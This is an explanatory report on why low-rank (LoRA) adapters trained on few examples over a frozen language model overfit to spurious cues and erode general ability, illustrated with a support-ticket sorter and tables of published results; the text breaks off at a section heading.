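# Overfitting and loss of general knowledge in adapters trained on few examples over a frozen language model

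## What is an adapter, and what can go wrong when it learns from few examples?

An adapter is a small set of trainable weights that engineers add to a large language model to teach it one task. The model's own weights, often billions of them, stay fixed while the adapter trains. Training an adapter takes little compute, and the most popular form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), has become the standard way to specialise an open model. An adapter trained on only a few dozen examples may learn accidental patterns in those examples. The combined model may also get worse at unrelated tasks, even though its original weights have not changed.

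### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the frozen base model

Developers pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its weights to better predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). This produces a general-purpose model, with grammar, facts and some skill at reasoning spread across the same weights. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose, called the target task. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

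Full fine-tuning takes a lot of memory and storage. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of 16 GB of GPU memory per billion weights, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 128 GB. Much of that memory holds gradients and the optimiser's running record for each weight, which frozen weights don't need. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) compares storage for GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights take up 350 GB. A hundred fully fine-tuned copies would fill about 35 TB, while one shared copy plus a hundred LoRA adapters of 35 MB each would take roughly 354 GB.

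So people freeze the pretrained model (the base model from here on) and train only the adapter. Scarce data is another reason to do this. Karimi Mahabadi, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *PERFECT* that updating every weight on a handful of examples uses the examples inefficiently and makes training unstable. When they fine-tuned all 355 million weights of the language model RoBERTa-large on 16 labelled film-review sentences per class, accuracy on new sentences averaged 81.4% but was only 70.0% in the worst run. Their own method, which freezes the model and trains bottleneck adapters (described below) together with a new representation of the labels, averaged 90.7% and scored 88.2% in its worst run. Because the method also changes how labels are represented, the improvement can't be attributed to freezing alone.

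### How LoRA changes a layer

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, and each layer multiplies its input by several of them. LoRA replaces such a matrix with a sum:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

W₀ is the frozen matrix, with d rows and k columns. A and B are thin trainable matrices. A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The number r, called the rank, sets how many independent directions the update can use. The constant α (alpha) is chosen before training, and α/r is the LoRA scaling.

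A maps an input vector x to r numbers, B maps those to a vector of the layer's output size, and the layer adds the scaled result to W₀x. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the update is zero at first and the adapted model gives the same outputs as the base model. After training, an engineer can add the scaled product BA to W₀, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the base model.

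Bottleneck adapters, an older method, are small networks inserted inside each layer. They shrink the layer's output, pass it through a nonlinear function, expand it again and add the original back. They slow the model down, by 20 to 30% when Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 medium on one input at a time. Learned prefixes are trainable vectors placed before the input or inside the attention calculation, and they steer the model much as a prompt would. They use up some of the space available for text.

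A frozen matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B hold 65,536 weights each, so the adapter adds 131,072 trainable weights, or 0.78% of the matrix it modifies. With 32 training examples, that is 4,096 trainable weights per example. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers raises the figure to 262,144 per example. People who call LoRA "small" are usually comparing it only with the base model, but the adapter is very large compared with its training data.

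### Three failures in one ticket sorter

Suppose a company wants a model to sort support tickets into "billing" and "technical". Someone labels 16 tickets of each kind and trains a LoRA adapter on them. By chance, most of the technical tickets came from the mobile app and end with "Sent from my phone". An adapter that relies on that line can get most of the 32 right, but it does badly on next week's tickets, when billing complaints also come from phones. This is overfitting, which means the adapter has learned patterns in the training examples that do not carry over to new examples of the target task.

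Staff then leave the adapter switched on and ask the same model to summarise a contract. The summary is worse than the base model's would have been, or perhaps the reply is just the word "billing". The model has lost some general ability, meaning its performance on everything other than the target task, such as general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Researchers call this drop from the base model's performance "forgetting", whether or not the lost ability can be recovered.

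The remaining failure is easier to miss: knowledge can stay intact in the frozen weights without affecting the answer. Suppose a customer writes, "There's a chargeback on my March invoice, and I only noticed when the app crashed." When asked what a chargeback is, the base model correctly explains that a bank has reversed a card payment. That fact is enough to determine the correct label, but the adapted model still labels the message "technical" because the adapter's response to "app" and "crashed" outweighs it. A separate section explains why this happens.

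The chargeback ticket looks like any other overfitting error in the company's accuracy figures, but the remedies may differ. More labelled tickets would probably weaken the phone-signature shortcut, while the chargeback error also suggests giving the base model more influence over the answer. A developer can tell these errors apart by scoring new tickets, then scoring unrelated questions with the adapter on and off, and then asking the base model about the fact needed to label a misclassified ticket correctly.

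An adapter can lose general knowledge even when it generalises to new examples of its target task. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on 1,000 examples per task. The adapted models improved on new examples of those tasks by 2.5 points on average, while their general scores fell by 15.4.

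### Why frozen weights do not mean unchanged behaviour

An adapter can make a model act as if it has forgotten something, even though the original weights are unchanged. The layer's output is the sum of the frozen term W₀x and the adapter's term. If W₀x scores the right word 2 points higher than a wrong one, and the adapter's term scores the wrong word 3 points higher than the right one, the wrong word wins by 1.

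The adapter also has no built-in mechanism for limiting its update to tickets. In the worked example, A responds to 16 directions in a space of 4,096. The update is zero only for an input with no component along any of them. Many such vectors exist, but the internal representation of a contract is very unlikely to be one of them. So an adapter trained on tickets acts, strongly or weakly, on nearly every input.

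Riemer and colleagues argue that because the product of LoRA's two thin matrices can be merged into the whole of W₀, LoRA can affect every weight in it. They conclude that LoRA models are "just as prone to overwriting knowledge" as fully fine-tuned ones. Their experiments don't test this comparison because they train only adapters.

Because the base model's weights are frozen, switching the adapter off normally restores the base model exactly. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the guide to adapters in a widely used software library, describes a single command for this. According to MindNLP, another library, disabling the adapter will not reproduce the base model's output if the developer also trained the base model's bias terms (constants added to a layer's output). Some LoRA variants, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation, alter the base weights before training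 starts, so the safe course with those is to reload the original model. If someone has merged the adapter into W₀ and discarded it, it can no longer be switched off.

Without the adapter, the model loses the ticket sorting it learned. If the company's software can tell tickets from other requests, it can turn the adapter on only for tickets, and the forgetting no longer matters. This doesn't fix the phone signature and chargeback errors, which happen while the adapter has to be on.

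### How few is few

In this report, few-shot training means updating weights on a handful to a few hundred labelled examples, and small-data training means using about a thousand. Much of the evidence on forgetting comes from runs with a thousand examples or many more, so applying it to a run with 32 tickets is an extrapolation.

Researchers count training examples in different ways. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use 16 per class, plus a validation set of the same size for choosing settings. They keep the validation set small because a large one would provide extra labelled data. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) uses the same numbers on 17 datasets and trains its LoRA baseline for 1,000 steps of eight examples, so in a two-class task the adapter trains on each example 250 times. In *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026) count all classes together,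 so their 16 examples would be about eight per class in the ticket sorter.

Hu and colleagues showed how much the number of training examples matters by training GPT-3 on subsets of MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The figures are percentage accuracy on validation examples, where guessing scores 33.3%.

| Training examples | Full fine-tuning | Prefix at the input | Prefix at every layer | LoRA |
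|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.2 | 37.6 | 48.3 | 63.8 |
| 1,000 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| 10,000 | 88.9 | 79.5 | 85.9 | 89.2 |
| 392,000 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 89.6 | 91.7 |

LoRA performs best at 100 examples, but it still scores nearly 28 points lower than with the full set. Most of that gap closes by 1,000 examples, which is one reason to be careful about treating few-shot and small-data results as interchangeable. These scores do not measure general ability.

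With so few examples, a developer can put them in the prompt instead of training an adapter. This is called in-context learning, and it cannot cause forgetting in the sense used here because no weights change. GPT-3 scored only 40.6% on MNLI with six examples in its prompt, but it dates from 2020 and newer models use prompts far better, so a developer with 32 tickets should probably try this first.

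### Learning the new and keeping the old

Training lowers the error on the training examples, but the developer wants low error on whatever the model will meet later, which may be more of the same task, the old general work, or something new. Riemer and colleagues use this mismatch to explain forgetting. Each consecutive step on tickets optimizes the model as if all future inputs will be tickets, and the more steps there are, the less likely they are to also suit other inputs. Plasticity is the ability to learn the new task, and stability is the ability to keep the old abilities. How much stability matters depends on the use. For example, a model that will only sort tickets may not need to keep its French.

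Plasticity and stability have to be measured separately. Plasticity is simpler to measure, by scoring the model on new examples of the target task. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) notes that stability would ideally be tested on the pretraining data, but developers rarely release it, so researchers use substitutes. Riemer and colleagues average six public tests covering common sense, coding, instruction-following, general knowledge, truthfulness and the resolution of ambiguous pronouns. That average would not reflect losses in other areas.

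Sawada and Goyal (2026) measured this trade-off in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*. They trained a Qwen model of half a billion weights on a million tokens of mathematics, translation and Hausa instructions. That is probably several thousand examples, well outside the few-shot range. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Standard LoRA reached 4.77 on the training mixture and 19.6 on Wikipedia text, their stand-in for the pretraining data. Three much more tightly constrained adapters reached 13.0 to 13.2 on Wikipedia, but a worse 9.7 to 11.5 on the mixture. The constrained adapters forgot less largely because they learned less from the new data. The mixture score measures fit to the training data, so it does not distinguish learning from memorising.

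The trade-off between learning the new data and keeping general knowledge is not fixed. Sawada and Goyal added a penalty that spreads the LoRA update over more directions and got 4.53 on the mixture and 14.65 on Wikipedia, better than standard LoRA on both. It is an open question whether anything similar happens with 32 tickets, and a developer would have trouble finding out. On a validation set of 32 tickets, a single ticket changes the accuracy by about three points. The set also contains only tickets, so a developer who uses that score to choose settings won't see whether the contract summaries got worse.

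## How can so few trainable weights overfit?

Training an adapter means lowering a number called the loss. For one ticket in the sorter described above, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when the model is confident and wrong. Each training step averages the loss over some examples, works out which small change to each trainable weight would lower it, and makes that change. An adapter can lower the loss by learning the task or by learning accidental patterns in the training examples.

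### Two ways to lower the loss

Before training, the base model may begin its reply with "This ticket seems to be about", which leaves little probability for the bare word "billing". The adapter soon learns to answer with one of the two labels. A model that splits its probability evenly between them has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693, and it can reach that loss without using the ticket's content. To reduce the loss further, the adapter has to learn something in the tickets that correlates with the label.

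The adapter could learn to tell technical tickets from billing tickets by the subject of the complaint. It could also rely on the label word itself, if several customers with crashes happened to write "Dear technical support". It could use length, if technical tickets are longer because people paste in error logs, or phrasing, if the billing customers all wrote their complaints as questions. If every technical ticket in the sample is about the same faulty update, the adapter may learn that topic instead of technical problems in general.

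These cues grow in the adapter the same way the real signal does. B starts at zero, so the first step changes only B. Each ticket adds one term to that change, the error on the ticket multiplied by the r numbers that A extracts from it. Whatever the technical tickets share adds up, while whatever varies among them tends to cancel. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) formalises this by splitting each example's gradient (its contribution to the weight change) into a part for the task and a part for a shortcut, such as a writing style that the people who assembled the data accidentally tied to the task. The split is a modelling assumption, but it shows why a shortcut present in every example gets as much reinforcement as the task.

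Small samples produce such shortcuts by chance. Suppose a yes-or-no feature of a ticket has nothing to do with its label and is present half the time. With eight tickets, the chance that it matches every label, or is opposite to every label, is 1 in 128. Among 1,000 independent features like this, about eight would predict every label. With 32 tickets, a perfect match becomes very unlikely, but about seven of the 1,000 would still match, or be opposite to, at least three quarters of the labels. Real features aren't independent coin flips, so these figures are only a rough guide.

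### Eight tickets and a phone signature

Suppose four technical tickets all end with "Sent from my phone" and four billing tickets don't. A ticket's content counts as +1 if it describes a technical problem and −1 if it describes a billing problem. The signature counts as +2 if present and −2 if absent. The signature gets the larger number because it is the same few words every time, while customers describe their problems in many ways.

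A tiny model gives each ticket the score a × content + b × signature and converts the score into a probability of "technical" with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score). Both a and b start at zero. Training on each of the eight tickets increases b twice as much as a, so b always equals 2a. After training, someone sends a billing complaint from a phone.

| a | b | Loss on the eight training tickets | Training tickets correct | Loss on the new billing ticket |
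|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | guessing | 0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.313 | 8 of 8 | 1.037 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.079 | 8 of 8 | 1.701 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.007 | 8 of 8 | 3.049 |

The new ticket's score is −a + 2b, or 3a, so the model labels it "technical" from the first step. More training only increases its confidence in this wrong answer. The signature decides the label of every ticket, so if next week's customers use phones regardless of their problem, the model will be right half the time, no better than guessing.

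Content and signature predict the first eight training tickets equally well, but a ninth, a billing complaint with the phone signature, fits only the content rule. On the first step the nine tickets together push a by 9 units and b by 14, so the signature still dominates. The ninth ticket's loss then rises while the others' falls, which gives it more influence on later steps. With enough steps, the model's rule approaches one that uses content alone. A real adapter has thousands of weights per ticket, so it can instead keep the signature rule and store the ninth ticket as an exception, perhaps by the customer's name.

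Trained language models make the same kind of error. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) gives the example of a famous film-maker's name, which a model can learn to treat as a sign of a positive or negative review. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) examined a model fine-tuned on reviews where "movie" tended to appear with the negative label. After fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" in the model's internal representation had come to include "disappointing" and "fooled". The word "film", which had no such link to a label, kept much the same kind of neighbours as before. The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, not an adapter, but its result is one argument for the KL penalty, which discourages the adapted model's predictions from moving away from the base model's and is covered in a later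 section.

### How much an adapter can store

In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how much LoRA adapters can memorize by training them on lists of names and phone numbers, which have no pattern to learn, and then prompting the model with each name. Each adapter was in a single layer of a model with 8 billion weights. The lists ran from about 100 to 3,200 entries for Qwen3 and from about 250 to 8,000 for Llama 3.1. The figures below are the percentage of phone numbers the model reproduced exactly, averaged over list lengths.

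| Rank | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 55.5 | 84.8 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 18.7 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 47.0 | 59.3 |

A label that is either "billing" or "technical" holds one bit of information, so the labels for 32 tickets hold 32 bits, about as much as a random ten-digit phone number. An adapter of ordinary size can easily store them.

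From these runs and a second set using long passages of text, some of it random, Xu and colleagues fitted what they call the parametric memory law:

ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

ΔL is the fall in average loss per token on the material the adapter is memorising, r is the rank, and ℓ is the number of tokens to memorise. C, α, β and b are constants fitted to the data, and this α is not the LoRA scaling factor. A higher rank increases the fall in loss, and longer material reduces it. The formula explained at least 98% of the variation in every setting. The fit excluded runs whose final loss was 0.69 or lower, so the law describes adapters with too little capacity to memorise the material fully. It shouldn't be used to predict what happens with a few dozen one-word labels, which are far from that regime.

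One of their tests was closer to the ticket sorter because it had a rule to learn. They trained adapters on 500 examples of 3x + 5y + 7, with x and y between 1 and 30, and tested them on 100 pairs from the training set and 100 new ones. At rank 16, the model got all 100 pairs from training right and 41% of the new ones. Answers range from 15 to 247, so 41% is far better than guessing. The adapter had evidently learned something about the rule, but it got the training pairs right without learning the rule fully.

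Shrinking the adapter didn't prevent overfitting. At rank 1 the model got 83% of the seen pairs right and 19% of the new ones, while at rank 4 it got 99% and 46%. With 100 test questions, gaps of a few points between ranks mean little, but the result at rank 1 is clearly worse. Having fewer weights made the model worse at learning the rule as well as at memorising the pairs.

### Memorising while accuracy holds steady

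In the toy case, the damage appears as wrong answers. But when the model has to write out a solution, heavy memorisation can leave accuracy on similar problems almost unchanged. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on up to 100,000 worked mathematics problems. On new problems, they tracked the accuracy of the final answer and the perplexity on the reference solution, which is e raised to the average loss per token.

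They tried five learning rates, which set the size of each training step. At 2e-6 (0.000002), the adapter still got fewer than 70% of a sample of the training problems right after ten epochs (passes through the data), so it hadn't memorised them. At 2e-4 and 5e-4, perplexity on new problems fell at first and then rose, but accuracy stayed stable. A low rate only delayed the rise. With 10,000 training problems and a rate of 2e-5, perplexity reached 16 after 20 epochs, while accuracy on new problems remained above 70%. They call this state over-memorisation.

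At each position, minimizing the loss raises the score of the token in the reference solution and lowers the scores of all the others, including tokens that begin an equally valid solution. Repeating this makes the model extremely confident in one way of writing solutions. If a new problem's reference solution is written differently, its perplexity rises sharply, but the model's own solution can still reach the right answer.

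Longer training can lower an adapter's accuracy on other problems even when accuracy on familiar ones holds steady. Ruan and colleagues compared an adapter after three and ten epochs of training at a learning rate of 2e-4. On grade-school problems of the kind used in training, accuracy went from 75.6% to 76.4%. On six other test sets, average accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. When a harmless opening phrase such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together" was added to the prompt, the ten-epoch model scored 1.7 points lower than the three-epoch one. These losses are modest, and both models had far more training data than a few-shot run would.

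They also trained on smaller sets. One run used 300 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and another used 10,000 programming examples.

| Epoch | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 300 examples: perplexity | 4.80 | 4.51 | 7.47 | 14.77 | 30.08 | 40.53 |
| GPQA, 300 examples: accuracy (%) | 5.4 | 21.6 | 22.3 | 25.0 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Programming, 10,000 examples: perplexity | 1.66 | 1.82 | 2.13 | 2.58 | 3.26 | 4.08 |
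| Programming, 10,000 examples: accuracy (%) | 37.8 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 50.6 | 48.2 | 50.6 |

Ruan and colleagues read both runs as examples of stable accuracy, which is fair for the programming run. But GPQA's questions have four answer options, so guessing scores 25%, and the adapter probably learned little more than the answer format. The GPQA run is the closest of theirs to few-shot training, but it can't show that memorising 300 examples is harmless.

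### Does LoRA memorise less than full fine-tuning?

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found that LoRA sharply reduces memorisation. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers for ten epochs, either updating all the weights or training a rank-16 LoRA adapter. They then had each model generate 1,000 texts from scratch and used plagiarism-detection software to compare them with the training papers. When each training text appeared 20 times, more than half of the fully fine-tuned model's outputs were paraphrases of training text, while the figure for LoRA stayed near zero. The result was similar for 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 medical conversations, where they measured how close in meaning each output was to its nearest training text.

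This doesn't conflict with the phone-book result, because the two experiments tested different things. Wang and Li gave the model only a marker that starts the text and checked whether it produced training material. Xu and colleagues gave the model a name and checked whether it produced the matching number. An adapter that has overfit by memorizing the label of each training ticket may never recite a ticket unprompted. Low leakage is good news for a company with private data, but it is weak evidence of how well the sorter will handle new tickets.

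LoRA seems to slow memorisation without preventing it, so even its advantage in limiting leakage depends on how long training lasts. Ruan and colleagues tested whether an outsider could use the model's loss on a problem to tell if it had been in the training set. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the score rose from 58.5 after three epochs of LoRA training to 72.2 after ten. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorisation from LoRA after 20 epochs on 3,000 examples. Full fine-tuning was still worse in Ruan and colleagues' runs, where its perplexity on new problems started rising around epoch 3, earlier than with the adapters, and ended higher.

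### When the adapter has learned too little

A low score after few-shot training may be a sign of underfitting, where the adapter has barely learned anything, rather than overfitting. The most detailed evidence comes from Subedi and colleagues, who trained LoRA adapters of rank 8 on BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, using 16 to 256 labelled examples in total. They covered six classification tasks and repeated each run with three random seeds.

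PivotLoRA is based on the observation that A hardly moves early in training, because its gradient is proportional to B, which begins at zero. The adapter is therefore stuck for a while with the directions that A happened to start with. A random A of rank 8 in BERT's 768-dimensional space captures on average about 1% of the signal that separates the classes. PivotLoRA instead runs the training examples through the frozen model and starts A with the directions along which the examples vary most. On the best-suited task, those directions captured 84% of the signal. After three epochs, the method also rescales A and adjusts B to keep their product, and hence the model's output, unchanged.

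The table gives accuracy in percent on two of the tasks, classifying film reviews (two classes) and news topics (four classes). LoRA+ is LoRA with a learning rate 16 times higher for B than for A. The training steps are calculated from the paper's 15 epochs and batch size of 16.

| Training examples | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
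| Reviews, LoRA | 52.4 | 54.6 | 65.2 | 77.2 | 84.4 |
| Reviews, LoRA+ | 55.1 | 56.9 | 53.8 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| Reviews, PivotLoRA | 54.3 | 63.3 | 79.5 | 82.3 | 85.0 |
| News, LoRA | 43.1 | 46.6 | 64.0 | 80.7 | 85.5 |
| News, LoRA+ | 69.5 | 73.0 | 61.9 | 64.6 | 59.4 |
| News, PivotLoRA | 60.0 | 70.5 | 83.4 | 86.6 | 87.8 |

PivotLoRA beat LoRA in 29 of the 30 combinations of task and sample size, and its lead shrank as the data grew. With 16 examples, LoRA scored barely above guessing on film reviews, but it had trained for only 15 steps, while the LoRA baseline in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* took 1,000. In the PivotLoRA experiment, larger samples also came with more training steps, so the improvement with sample size reflects both more data and more training.

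Several results suggest that the adapter needed to learn more. At 16 and 32 examples, raising B's learning rate improved accuracy on news topics by more than 26 points. When Subedi and colleagues started A about ten times smaller, still with random directions, the average score fell at all five sample sizes, probably because a smaller A makes each step change the output less. At 64 examples, they tried learning rates of a quarter and four times the standard one. Choosing the best rate for each task raised LoRA's average score on three tasks from 0.522 to 0.622 and reduced PivotLoRA's lead from 0.139 to 0.045. Full fine-tuning, with about 370 times as many trainable weights, beat LoRA on the same three tasks, but it should have done worse if surplus weights were the main problem.

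Bigger steps alone aren't enough. With 64 examples, a random A and a much higher learning rate for B scored 44.4% on news topics, while the same learning rates with directions taken from the examples scored 75.1%. LoRA+ gave the same answer to every input on most tasks with 128 or more examples, which is a training failure rather than overfitting. Some tasks were too hard for this model with so little data. On MNLI, the three-way sentence-pair test, no method scored above 46% even with 256 examples.

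The scoring method also favours the underfitting explanation. Each adapter was tested after every epoch and its best result was reported, so a run that peaked and then overfitted would keep its peak score. This explanation is my inference, since accuracy on new examples alone can't distinguish underfitting from overfitting.

### Telling the two apart with loss curves

Plotting two losses during training distinguishes underfitting from overfitting. One is the loss on the training examples and the other is the loss on held-out examples, which the adapter never trains on. If both are high and still falling, the adapter is underfitting, and more steps or larger ones should help. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss has started to rise, the adapter is overfitting. In a two-label task, a training loss stuck near 0.693 means that the adapter is not yet using the content of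 the tickets at all.

*Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) gives an example of overfitting in a LoRA adapter with 11.5 million trainable weights, trained on a few hundred competition mathematics problems.

| Training step | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not reported | 0.928 |
| 200 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| 400 | 0.054 | 0.555 |
| 600 | 0.014 | 0.616 |
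| 800 | 0.013 | 0.787 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.826 |

Stopping this run after a few dozen steps would have produced an underfitted adapter, and letting it finish would have produced an overfitted one. The learning rate can also determine whether an adapter underfits or overfits. *TLoRA+* (2026) compared three rates on two sentence-pair tasks, whose standard training sets have roughly 2,500 and 3,700 examples. At 2e-4 the held-out loss dropped quickly and then rose, at 5e-5 it was still falling when training ended, and at 1e-4 it nearly levelled off.

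Held-out loss can also rise while accuracy stays flat, as it did for Ruan and colleagues. In a mathematics task, this pattern may mean only that the model gives high probability to fewer ways of writing a solution. But a ticket has one correct label, so in ticket classification this pattern usually means that the model is growing more confident in its mistakes, as the toy model did with the phone complaint.

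Neither loss curve will reveal a shortcut that also works on the held-out tickets. If the company labels 64 tickets from the same week and holds back half, "Sent from my phone" may predict the label equally well in both halves, in which case both losses will fall. A developer who suspects this can remove the line from the held-out tickets that have it, add it to the ones that don't, and count how many of the model's labels change.

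## How much general ability is lost when the base weights stay frozen?

Researchers measure forgetting by giving the base model and the adapted model the same tests on unrelated subjects and comparing the scores. For LoRA adapters, published results range from no loss to an average fall of about 25 points out of 100. Part of that spread comes from how far each training step moves the adapter. The kind of text the adapter learns to write and the choice of tests probably explain much of the rest.

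### Learning less and forgetting less

Some evidence suggests that LoRA protects general ability. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared it with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-weight model. They used about 110,000 question-and-answer pairs in programming or 395,000 in mathematics for instruction training, and up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages for continued pretraining.

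The table shows general ability after training, measured as the average accuracy, in percent, on three tests: choosing a plausible next event in an everyday scene, working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and answering school science questions.

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens | 54.5 | 61.7 (rank 256) |
| Code, 110,000 questions | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
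| Mathematics, 16 billion tokens (full) and 20 billion (LoRA) | 61.3 | 61.6 (rank 256) |
| Mathematics, 395,000 questions | 55.9 | 56.7 (rank 256) |

After training on programming, LoRA kept 7 to 10 points more general ability than full fine-tuning, but after training on mathematics the difference was under a point. LoRA also tended to learn less. After four epochs on the programming questions, adapters of rank 16 and 64 solved 35.8% and 41.7% of a set of short coding problems, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best. An adapter of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on those problems and still forgot less. On the mathematics questions, full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

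Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will obviously forget less. It is harder to tell whether LoRA forgets less for the same amount learned, and their results on this were mixed across four datasets. They also found that forgetting grew with longer training and higher rank. Even their smallest dataset had over 3,000 times as many examples as the 32 used for the ticket sorter.

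### What a thousand examples can cost

The 15.4-point average loss that Riemer and colleagues reported came from training on much smaller datasets, with 1,000 examples per task. They used four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, already tuned to follow instructions, and trained a separate adapter for each size on each of five writing tasks: simplifying a passage, replying with empathy in a conversation, writing the question that a long answer addresses, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing a headline. They repeated each combination of size and task with seven random seeds, for 35 runs per model size.

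The adapters had rank 32 and less than 0.5% as many weights as the base model. The general score is the average over the six public tests described earlier.

| Model size (billion weights) | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General score before training | 48.1 | 58.4 | 66.2 | 68.3 |
| General score after training | 38.8 | 44.0 | 49.1 | 47.4 |
| Fall in general score | 9.3 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 20.9 |
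| Gain on the target tasks | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

After training, the 14-billion-weight model scored lower than the 1.5-billion-weight model had before training. Larger models lost more points and a larger share of their starting score, from 19% for the smallest to 31% for the largest. Riemer and colleagues present this as a warning against assuming that a large model is safe from forgetting. But they chose the rank, scaling and learning rate from trial runs with the 3-billion-weight model and used them for every size, so the larger models may have lost more because these settings suited them less well.

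The gains and losses are in different units, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The target score is BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close a reply is in meaning to a reference reply. The base models already scored about 81 on it, so a gain of 2.5 could be more useful than it looks. The loss is still large for such short training, since one pass through 1,000 examples in batches of eight takes only 125 steps. A KL penalty and replay removed most of the loss, as a later section explains.

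### Losing general ability without learning the task

*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and nine other adapter methods. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for four epochs on either 50,000 mathematics problems or 23,000 medical questions. The target score is average accuracy on competition mathematics or on a set of medical tests. The general score averages tests of instruction following, factual knowledge and reasoning.

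They also tried two kinds of training. In supervised training, which all the runs described so far used, the model learns to reproduce written answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The table gives scores in percent, each from a single run, with LoRA at rank 8.

| Model and training | Mathematics | General, after mathematics | Medicine | General, after medicine |
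|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base model | 35.3 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, supervised, full | 50.6 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen, supervised, LoRA | 42.5 | 39.2 | 47.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen, reinforcement, full | 47.6 | 48.7 | 46.2 | 43.2 |
| Qwen, reinforcement, LoRA | 46.9 | 48.3 | 47.1 | 42.8 |
| Llama, base model | 27.8 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama, supervised, full | 33.9 | 39.8 | 44.3 | 26.0 |
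| Llama, supervised, LoRA | 24.1 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 28.0 |
| Llama, reinforcement, full | 29.8 | 52.2 | 45.9 | 51.8 |
| Llama, reinforcement, LoRA | 28.8 | 52.2 | 45.0 | 53.5 |

Supervised LoRA on Qwen only loosely matches the 2024 result. In mathematics, it learned about half as much as full fine-tuning and forgot about 60% as much. In medicine, it gained 1.6 points on the target and lost 10.9 on general ability, while full fine-tuning gained 7.3 and lost 12.6. LoRA therefore forgot a little less in medicine, but far more per point gained. Raising the rank to 32 didn't change this much, as the medical adapter gained 3.1 points and lost 11.5.

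On Llama, the supervised LoRA adapter for mathematics lost 3.7 points on mathematics and 16.5 on general ability, and the medical adapter lost 3.1 on medicine and 25.0 on general ability. LoRA scored below the base model on both target subjects at every rank from 4 to 32.

Part of the drop in Llama's scores is probably not due to lost knowledge. Huang and colleagues ran six additional tests on the Llama adapters trained on mathematics. On the ambiguous-pronoun test, where every question has two options, the supervised adapter scored 12.2% and the reinforcement learning adapter scored 55.7%. Random guesses in the expected form would score about 50%, so the supervised adapter probably often failed to give an answer that the scorer could use.

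The damage was uneven across the other tests too. The supervised adapter scored 39.7% on school science, against 77.6% for the one trained with reinforcement learning, but the two scored within a point of each other on common sense and about four points apart on school mathematics. Training answers could run to 8,192 tokens, while the general tests allowed a context of 1,024, so an adapted model that reasoned at length may have run out of room before reaching its answer. Even if so, a user with the same limit would get a worse reply.

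The losses under reinforcement learning were much smaller. LoRA's largest was 4.2 points, for Qwen after medical training. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model training on its own answers, which keeps it close to its usual behaviour. That's plausible, but they also used a learning rate 20 times lower for adapters in reinforcement learning (1e-5 against 2e-4) and stopped after 200 steps, compared with about 780 in the supervised mathematics runs. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the training method from the effects of a lower learning rate and fewer steps.

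### When almost nothing is lost

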